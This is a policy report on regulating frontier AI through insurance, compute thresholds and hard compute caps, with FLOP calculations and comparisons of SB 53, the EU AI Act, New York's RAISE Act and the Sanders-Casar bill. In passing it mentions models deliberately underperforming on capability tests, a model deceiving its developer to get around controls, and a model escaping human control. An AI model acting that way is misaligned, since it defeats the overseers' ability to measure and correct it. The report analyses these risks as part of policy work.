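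Specialist insurers are filling some of the gap. Trout lists start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo, as well as his own employer, and large insurers such as Munich Re and Chubb. But as of late 2025, their products covered only small and medium-sized accidents that harm customers. They might help a shop whose chatbot promises the wrong refund, but not the victims of an escaped computer worm.

Little is publicly known about how much insurance frontier developers have. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true amount was much lower. The largest technology companies can insure themselves through captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover.

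These sums are small compared with the harms that legislators have in mind. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The vetoed SB 1047 set the damage threshold at $500 million.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Up to $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover in October 2025 |
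| $500 million | Property damage in SB 1047, and roughly where Trout expects the market for AI catastrophe cover to fail |
| $1 billion | Property damage in SB 53 |
| $2 billion | Minimum cover in Trout's example of a good mandate |
| $16.3 billion | Price-Anderson limit for an accident at one reactor |
| $20 billion | Trout's estimate of the most that one company can insure commercially |
| More than $90 billion | Damage to the public from Fukushima |

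If a legislature required $1 billion of cover, to match SB 53, developers might find no insurer willing to sell it, and the requirement would then act as a ban on releasing frontier models. If the law allowed captives (insurers owned by the companies they cover), the ban would affect only companies that couldn't insure themselves, so Alphabet and Microsoft could continue while smaller rivals had to stop. Legislators could avoid both results by arranging for a mutual or joint insurer before the requirement takes effect, or by starting with an amount that insurers already sell and raising it as the market grows.

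## Setting a compute threshold for reporting and safety duties

Compulsory insurance works only if someone can price the risk. A legislature can set a compute threshold without pricing the risk, but it has to choose a figure that covers the dangerous models and will continue to cover them.

### Counting the operations

A dense model uses all of its parameters (the numbers it adjusts as it learns) on every piece of text. For such a model, a good approximation is

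training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

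This is above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below California's 10²⁶.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design instead of a dense one. They send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should include only the parameters active for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using all 671 billion parameters in the formula would give a figure 18 times the correct one.

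The other method starts from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Chips never run at full speed in practice. At 40% of full speed, training the 400-billion-parameter model would take 40,000 of these chips about 12 weeks. A cloud company could make this estimate from its rental records without seeing the model.

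### What belongs in the count

The formula covers pre-training, but developers do much more to a model before releasing it. They fine-tune it on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. They may also use one model to write synthetic training data for another.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a dense 1-trillion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens, then uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Three trillion of the training tokens are synthetic, and a model of the same size generated them using two operations per parameter per token.

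| What the law counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Also the generation of synthetic data | 1.02 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Only the last method puts this model over 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler would use the first. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% more compute, and that companies fine-tuning someone else's model would have to recalculate the total for every version. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but doesn't mention synthetic data. The EU AI Act's recitals, which help courts interpret it, include synthetic data as well.

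Heim and Koessler's second reason is less convincing now than when they gave it. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) cite industry observers who put post-training at 10–20% of a model's compute, and many observers expect the share to grow. They also ask whether a developer should count compute from a run that crashed and restarted, or from an experimental technique that didn't improve the model. If a deployed model keeps learning from its users, its total compute might never stop rising.

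At least for now, these disputes matter only to developers close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute behind leading models has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the 21% gap between the lowest and highest totals in the table equals about seven weeks of growth. A statute could settle most cases by listing what counts toward the total. But if reinforcement learning came to use as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would halve the total.

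A drafter also has to specify whose compute counts. Suppose one company trains a base model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a sister company adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The result is a frontier model under SB 53. But AGORA's copy of the statute defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the frontier-model threshold. Read literally, this covers neither company. SB 53 combines affiliated companies' revenue, but not their compute. A court might read the definition less literally, but one more sentence in the statute would remove the doubt. The current wording does protect an ordinary start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model for bookkeeping from being classed as a frontier developer.

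### The laws

| Law | Compute figure | Additional test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Tell the government about training runs, security and safety tests | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can also designate models on other grounds | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
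| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for further duties | Publish a transparency report and report incidents; larger developers must also publish and follow a safety framework | $1 million per violation, for larger developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for further duties | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
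| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for further duties | Similar to New York's, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ | Advanced technology with a broad effect on people's safety or rights | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order to comply | In force since January 2026, with fines suspended for at least a year |

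This report infers the Illinois figure from the California and New York statutes, which both use 10²⁶. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the Illinois statute as largely modelled on them.

These laws penalise a breach whether or not anyone gets hurt. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Illinois has the same rule for its attorney general, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that the Illinois statute gives private parties no right to sue.

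The American penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, so it alone would rarely justify delaying a profitable release. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state cut both by 90% to bring them closer to California's.

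### What the duties require

Under SB 53, any frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. For smaller developers, the report mainly describes the product, including the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. They must also publish a framework that explains how they identify dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased weights and respond to incidents.

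The framework covers models that a developer uses only internally, to which products liability is hard to apply. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

SB 53 lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains, then penalises it for not following the framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. "We will test for cyber capabilities before release" is much easier to comply with than a promise of six weeks of testing by an outside laboratory. Illinois partly addresses this by requiring a yearly audit, which can show whether a developer kept its promises but can't make weak promises stronger. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit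 a first in the United States, and a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft adds that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. New York lawmakers dropped audits from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

Deadlines for reporting incidents also differ. California allows 15 days after discovery. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours, which in Illinois begin once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). A shorter deadline is more useful during an attack that is still spreading, though the report will contain more guesses.

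The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline. Most of California's categories require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into another company's servers and injured nobody, the incident would be reportable only if it fitted that exception. The state might therefore never hear about many of the near misses it would most like to study. A drafter could add unauthorised access to outside computers as a separate category.

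SB 53's penalty section applies only to *large* frontier developers. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and no sales could train one of the world's most powerful models. It would have to provide the basic transparency report and the incident reports, but the section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Like the California report on frontier AI, Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. The developer's duties would then depend on the results of a closer look. They compare this with environmental regulation, where a contaminant above a set concentration leads to a full risk assessment.

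Training compute is a suitable measure for the threshold because it is easy to measure and hard to game. A company could train its model to do badly on a regulator's benchmark while keeping its real abilities, but cutting training compute without improving its methods would produce a weaker model.

A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, so a law can require good security during training, when a thief could already steal the weights. Test results arrive too late to trigger this requirement. Outsiders can also check the compute figure without learning the developer's trade secrets, as in the cloud company's estimate.

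A compute threshold spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million. They admit that their assumptions about chip rental prices are optimistic, and the figures exclude staff and earlier experiments. A university laboratory would never come near the threshold, and a company that can spend $70 million on one training run can usually afford to test the resulting model.

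Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. More compute generally lowers a model's error rate, which generally makes the model more capable, and more capable models are generally more dangerous, but each of these relationships is only approximate. A large model might be harmless, and the danger from any model also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They therefore want a compute threshold to trigger mainly notification, testing and risk assessment, along with precautions, such as security measures, that a developer can drop if they prove unnecessary.

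The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, but lets its developer present evidence that it doesn't. SB 53 doesn't give developers that option. This is tolerable while its duties are mostly paperwork, but a legislature that wanted to require expensive safeguards above 10²⁶ FLOP should include it.

Some critics would prefer to measure dangerous capabilities directly. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that someone still has to decide which models to test. Without a filter, every start-up would have to pay to test whether its model could help make a bioweapon, even though the great majority of these models obviously couldn't. This is a strong argument for a cheap filter, but it doesn't show that compute will remain the best one.

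### Why the figure goes out of date

Ball had argued against compute thresholds earlier, in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Some American banking rules depend on a bank's size, and banks generally want to grow. But compute is a cost that AI companies would try to cut even if no law mentioned it, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of g each year. The time until a developer can match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ FLOP is then

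t = log 10 / log g

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that found better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, which matches the top row. If the gain is threefold a year, then by early 2029 a model using a tenth of the compute, far below California's threshold, will match one that barely crossed it in January 2027. If the gain is sixfold, this will happen in spring 2028.

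Cheaper chips have a slower effect. They let more companies cross the threshold but don't make a model of a given size more dangerous. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, so in about seven years a 10²⁶ run would cost what a 10²⁵ run costs now.

Distillation is a quicker way to get under a threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large one, and the student acquires much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Suppose training the student takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and generating the 3 trillion tokens it learns from takes another 6 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.4 × 10²⁵ puts the student above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but only if the law counts the compute used to generate synthetic data. Either way, the count excludes the compute used to train the large model, although the student couldn't exist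 without it.

New York's RAISE Act originally addressed this problem by covering models distilled from frontier models if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on JD Supra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) gives a definition for the amended law that mentions only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The distillation clause was worth keeping because the developer of a distilled model usually knows where its training data came from.

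Training-compute thresholds also miss the capability a model gains from compute at the time of use. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when it used more compute to answer a question, and other companies soon copied the approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, a much smaller version, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training. They also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

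Newer models don't always use more training compute than older ones. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on most tests. Meta's model had come out five months earlier and used about 11 times as much compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier, because OpenAI put more effort into reinforcement learning. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary.

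Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, prefer compute thresholds to developer-based thresholds. Given the same inference time, a model trained with more compute tends to do better, so a dangerous new ability is still most likely to appear first in the largest models. But two years later, many smaller models may have the same ability, and a fixed threshold will miss them.

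### Which way to move the line

Since the figure will go out of date, a legislature might want to change it every year, but it isn't obvious in which direction. It could raise the line to keep up with the largest models, whose compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Or it could lower the line to keep covering every model as able as today's 10²⁶ model. With a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, the two policies quickly diverge:

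| | Line that follows the largest models | Line that follows a fixed level of ability |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| After one year | 4 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| After two years | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |

After two years, the higher threshold is 144 times the lower one. It covers only a few rich companies, most of which already test their models. The lower threshold also covers many smaller developers, whose models will often be harmless.

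A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model that had officially passed 10²⁵ FLOP and a few that probably had. By mid-2025, Epoch counted more than 30. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. A regulator that can study ten models closely would have too many to handle at either threshold.

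Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that adjusts automatically, covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which is a manageable number. But a developer couldn't be sure before training whether a rival's larger run would take its model out of scope, and the regulator would need to know the compute of the largest model in the world, which may be secret.

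The right threshold depends on the law's purpose. If the government wants early warning of new dangers, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the largest models. If it wants to stop criminals from using abilities already known to be dangerous, the threshold should fall, at least at first, as models need less compute to reach those abilities. Heim and Koessler note that the threshold may not need to fall as fast as efficiency improves, because society can adapt. For instance, a model that can find security holes is less of a threat once software companies have used AI to find and fix their own.

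Laws also differ in who may change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure itself. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. Arnold and Bernardo think a law without a good way to update its figure will fail by default. To calm fears that an agency would extend the law to ordinary chatbots, they suggest a clause allowing updates to cover only the most advanced models or those that materially increase a named risk.

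### Thresholds on the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would define which companies the law covers instead of which models. In their example, the law would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The law could then cover all of the company's models, including a small one like o1-mini. It could also cover activities that don't involve any particular model, such as guarding a secret training method or screening for employees who might sabotage safety systems.

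This also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models, and under SB 53 someone has to decide when an adjustment is large enough to require another transparency report. A covered company could instead report every few months on any dangerous abilities it had found, regardless of what it counted as a separate model.

A company might try to escape the threshold by splitting its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long experience with this, and banking law, for example, treats companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think evasion would be easy to spot because so few companies are at the frontier. That is probably true of outright fraud, but ordinary accounting could be harder to police. Many engineers at a company like Alphabet work partly on AI and partly on search or advertising, so the company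 could honestly defend quite different totals for its AI work. A foreign developer's accounts would be even harder for a regulator to check.

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the bigger weakness, which is that a law covering only the biggest spenders will miss most of the developers that matter if dangerous abilities spread to cheap models. They admit they have no very good answer. A fixed compute threshold has the same weakness, since cheap models tend to use little compute.

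### Thresholds on money or ability

As chips get cheaper, a threshold based on training cost allows more compute, so it exempts small developers for longer than a fixed compute threshold would. Before the RAISE Act was amended, its threshold required both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. Cost is harder to verify than compute, because large buyers get secret discounts and some developers own their chips. A statute can fix most of this problem by valuing compute at market rental prices.

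Revenue is much easier to check, and companies rarely want to reduce it to avoid regulation. But it is a poor guide to a company's models, because a well-funded start-up can build a powerful model before it has any sales. Revenue is better suited to deciding how much paperwork a developer can afford, as California uses it, than to deciding which models are dangerous. Even for California's purpose, a better test would count investment as well as sales.

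Capability is closest to what legislators care about, and a capability threshold would cover an efficient or distilled model that falls below a compute threshold. But capability is also the hardest to measure. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in how testers phrase a request can change the result, and that failing to find an ability doesn't prove the model lacks it. A developer might also choose easy tests, and a model might deliberately underperform. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if a bad result brought new legal duties, developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

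| Threshold on | When the developer knows | Hardest thing to measure | Easiest way to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | Distil a larger model |
| Research spending | When it sets its budget | Staff and chips shared with other work | Split spending between companies |
| Training cost | Before training | The price of chips the developer owns | Buy compute cheaply from a partner |
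| Revenue | At the end of the year | Little | Develop the model before selling anything |
| Capability | During or after training | Abilities that the tests miss | Avoid testing, or train the model to fail |

Some researchers have proposed "effective compute", which adjusts the compute count for better algorithms. A threshold based on it would go out of date more slowly, but the adjustment depends on the choice of performance test, and a developer might have to reveal how much better its methods are than its rivals'. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation for now.

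A drafter can combine these measures, but it matters whether the law joins them with "and" or "or". A law that covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP *and* spend more than $1 billion on research exempts anyone who stays below either figure. With "or", the law also covers a big company whose models are all efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold, and a small company that pays for a very large training run. Arnold and Bernardo would pair a compute threshold with tests of capability, and let some developers apply for an exemption after months of safe use.

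None of the general thresholds deals well with specialised biological models, such as those that predict the shapes of proteins. Heim and Koessler report that these typically take about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. The revoked executive order set a separate threshold for them at 10²³ operations. SB 53 covers only models that are trained on broad data and can do a wide range of tasks, so it excludes most biological models, however much compute they use. Heim and Koessler are unsure that a lower threshold would help, because data quality matters more for these models and a great many laboratories could exceed such a threshold. A rule for biological models would probably have to depend on their training data and capabilities.

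## Setting a hard limit on compute

A legislature could use a compute cap to forbid very large training runs instead of attaching duties to them. Recently proposed caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Aguirre's limits on training and running

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the non-profit Future of Life Institute, proposes the highest limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times California's threshold, or run one at more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The US government would impose the limits first, then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. An international agency could later lower the limits as methods improved, or raise them if developers learned to guarantee safety.

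The limit on running speed is unusual because existing threshold laws are based only on training compute. A dense model with 1 trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so at 10²⁰ FLOP/s it could produce 50 million tokens per second, enough for a million copies writing 50 tokens per second each. A drafter would have to specify whether copies working on different tasks count as one system. If they don't, a company could run any number of cooperating agents without reaching the limit.

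Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and capable. Liability would give those developers a reason to be careful below the cap, which the cap alone would not do.

### The draft international agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, and relies heavily on verification because the two countries don't trust each other.

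MIRI's team would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and cap further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP. Developers could carry out runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. People could keep using today's models, and the coalition could make exceptions for fields it considered safe, such as self-driving cars. The limit would prevent anyone from repeating the training run for DeepSeek's V3, a model from December 2024.

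The agreement would also move most AI chips to monitored sites. Owners could keep unmonitored clusters only if each was no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40% of full speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10²² operations in 18 days, but would need five years to reach 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore keep experimenting, but a secret run above the ceiling would take far more chips than the laboratory could lawfully keep unmonitored. If a country kept breaking the rules, the others could go as far as sabotage or military force.

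### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill defines superintelligence by capability and uses compute to set the scope of a temporary pause. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the permanent ban covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The temporary pause covers "advanced" systems, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations.

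The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). So no one could exceed the 10²⁵ FLOP cap during the pause, and only companies with a charter could exceed it afterwards.

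A hard limit would affect many more companies than the few at the frontier, since developers had trained dozens of models above 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That may be true of the current version, but OpenAI couldn't train a larger successor until the pause ended.

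The permanent ban is harder to apply because a developer often learns what its model can do only after training it. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have already narrowed the definition once. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they released on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, which might have included some existing models. When they introduced the bill, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

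Casar also says the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive humans. Deception needs a careful definition, because some current chatbots have deceived people in tests.

Companies with charters would have to give regulators full access to their systems, staff and facilities. A company that broke the law could lose its charter and have to hand over its technology to be destroyed. Executives could go to prison for up to 20 years, although Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) indicates that these sentences are for reckless violations. An executive whose model was more capable than expected might therefore avoid prison, but would probably have to show that the company had taken that possibility seriously.

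The two versions of the bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee after the midterm elections (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). Both will almost certainly lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and a new version would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### What enforcement requires

If the compute limit is lower, inspectors have to find smaller clusters. The figures in this table are based on chips running at 40% of full speed.

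| Proposal | Ceiling | H100 chips needed to reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,000 |
| Sanders and Casar's pause | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 10,000 |
| Aguirre's training limit | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1 million |

A government first needs to know where the chips are. Advanced chips are easier to track than most goods because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. The United States has restricted exports of such chips to China since 2022, so part of the system exists. But exporters can lose track of chips after the first sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in a month if they were H100s in one cluster.

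Governments also need to know how the chips are used, so data centres would have to report large training runs. The revoked US executive order required owners of clusters above 10²⁰ FLOP/s to report them, and a Senate bill in the previous US Congress used the same capacity to define a covered data centre. That capacity equals about 100,000 H100s, so a site a tenth as large could exceed the 10²⁵ limit every month without having to report. A developer could split a run between several sites, so a reporting rule should add up each customer's use across all of them.

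A separate Sanders bill, from March 2026, would stop construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed safety and other laws. It would also require quarterly reports on each centre and give the Energy Department inspection and subpoena powers, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). No American agency routinely inspects data centres to see how much compute a training run uses. The European Commission can evaluate models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and demand information about them, but it would have trouble finding a run that a developer had concealed.

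Aguirre would build part of the enforcement into the chips. Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote system to keep working. Manufacturers would have to add this control to new chips, and there might never be a secure version for chips already in use.

Agreement between states is the furthest from being reached. No treaty limits training compute, and the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause wouldn't depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the AI industry, object to this. A short pause would do little for foreign rivals that are well behind, but the objection gets stronger the longer the pause lasts, because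 a foreign developer might catch up and release the same dangerous model.

### When a limit beats a charge

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when a regulator should limit an activity and when it should charge for it. With perfect information, either would give the same result, but the regulator has to choose before it knows how much cutting back will cost. If cutting back proves expensive, companies will do less of it under a charge, while a limit requires the same reduction whatever the cost.

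Let c be how quickly the cost of giving up one more unit rises as companies cut back, and h how quickly the harm from one more unit rises as they do more. If both rise in a straight line, the advantage of a charge over a limit is

σ²(c − h) / 2c²

where σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The charge is better if c is larger than h, and the limit is better if h is larger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator thinks developers should use 5 units of compute a year. It expects the fifth unit to be worth $50 million to them and to do $50 million of harm. Each unit is worth $10 million less than the one before. The regulator's estimate of these values is equally likely to be $20 million too high or too low. Under a charge of $50 million per unit, developers will use 7 units if compute proves more valuable than expected and 3 if it proves less valuable, whereas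 a limit of 5 units would keep them at 5 in both cases.

| | Harm per unit rises by $40 million with each unit | Harm per unit rises by $2.5 million with each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount, if compute is more valuable than expected | 5.4 units | 6.6 units |
| Best amount, if compute is less valuable than expected | 4.6 units | 3.4 units |
| Average loss to society from the charge | $64 million | $1 million |
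| Average loss to society from the limit | $4 million | $16 million |

If a slightly larger model could escape human control, the left column fits better and a limit makes sense. The right column fits ordinary harms, such as wrong answers about refunds, which grow gradually with use. Stopping developers just above today's largest models may block little useful work at first, but a ceiling far below those models could block a lot, and each further cut would probably do more damage than the last. Weitzman's argument therefore supports Aguirre's ceiling better than MIRI's, unless the danger begins well below today's largest models.

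In Weitzman's model, uncertainty about the harm is not by itself a reason to prefer a limit, because it affects both instruments equally. It does favour a limit if compute tends to be most dangerous when it is most valuable. That seems plausible for AI, since a breakthrough in hacking ability would attract both customers and criminals.

Strict liability differs somewhat from the charge in this comparison, which is a fixed fee per unit of compute. If a solvent developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its expected damages would rise with the harm, however steeply the harm rose. But if a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay its damages in full, its expected payments stop keeping up with the harm when the harm becomes catastrophic, which is when a limit is most useful.

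### Why compute is an awkward thing to limit

Weitzman's comparison works best when the regulator controls the thing that does the damage, such as a pollutant. Compute is only an input to a model, and the harm depends on what the model can do and how people use it.

Suppose the danger begins when a model can design a new pathogen. One developer needs 10²⁶ FLOP to train such a model, while a rival with better methods needs only 3 × 10²⁵. A cap of 5 × 10²⁵ stops the first developer but not the second. If the regulator knows only that the danger begins somewhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, expected harm rises gradually over that range, even though the real harm would arrive suddenly. This uncertainty also weakens the case for a limit, which is strongest when the regulator knows roughly where harm rises sharply.

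A compute cap also applies equally whether a developer keeps a model on an isolated machine or publishes its weights. Limiting capability instead would raise the same measurement problems as a capability threshold.

### What a cap rewards

To enforce a cap, a government only has to prove that a company performed more operations than the law allows. It doesn't need to find a victim or trace harm to a particular model, and it can stop a training run before anybody gets hurt. A cap can also be enforced against a company that couldn't pay for the damage from a catastrophe, because the company can still obey an order to turn off its chips.

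But a compute cap doesn't reward developers for taking precautions with models below the limit. Suppose two developers each train a model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under Aguirre's limit. One spends $300 million protecting its model from theft, and the other spends nothing. Both developers comply with the cap, although criminals are much more likely to obtain the second model.

A hard limit also blocks both safe and unsafe projects. A group of hospitals might need 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a model that only reads medical scans. The law could make an exception, but then officials would have to judge which projects are safe, and a compute limit is attractive partly because it avoids that judgement.

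Developers that can't use more compute will also try harder to get more out of what they have. If g is again the yearly gain in efficiency, a ceiling that starts at L must fall after t years to

L / gᵗ

to hold ability constant. If g is 3, Aguirre's 10²⁷ would have to fall to 1.2 × 10²⁵ after four years. If the cap itself spurred developers on and raised g to 4, the ceiling would have to fall to 3.9 × 10²⁴. In the first case, the cluster that could break the limit in a month shrinks from about a million H100s to 12,000, so enforcement gets harder every year. The cap also begins to restrict companies that were nowhere near it at the start.

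*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from MIRI's team, would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. If the ban slowed improvements in training methods, the compute ceiling could fall more slowly. But a better training method can fit in a short document, so governments would have to watch researchers as well as chips. In the United States, a ban on publishing such research would also face a First Amendment challenge.

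### How supporters reply

The best argument for a cap is that nobody yet knows what precautions would be enough for the most capable systems. Liability rewards developers for taking precautions, but that helps little if no known precaution works. The hospitals' objection is also somewhat weaker, because nobody can exempt the safe projects without knowing which ones are safe. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Someone who agrees with him should be willing to give up many useful models.

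This argument is strongest for models larger than any that exist. For smaller models, developers already know some precautions that help, such as guarding the weights and isolating agents during dangerous tests. A high legal cap doesn't give developers a reason to take these precautions, which is why Aguirre adds liability.

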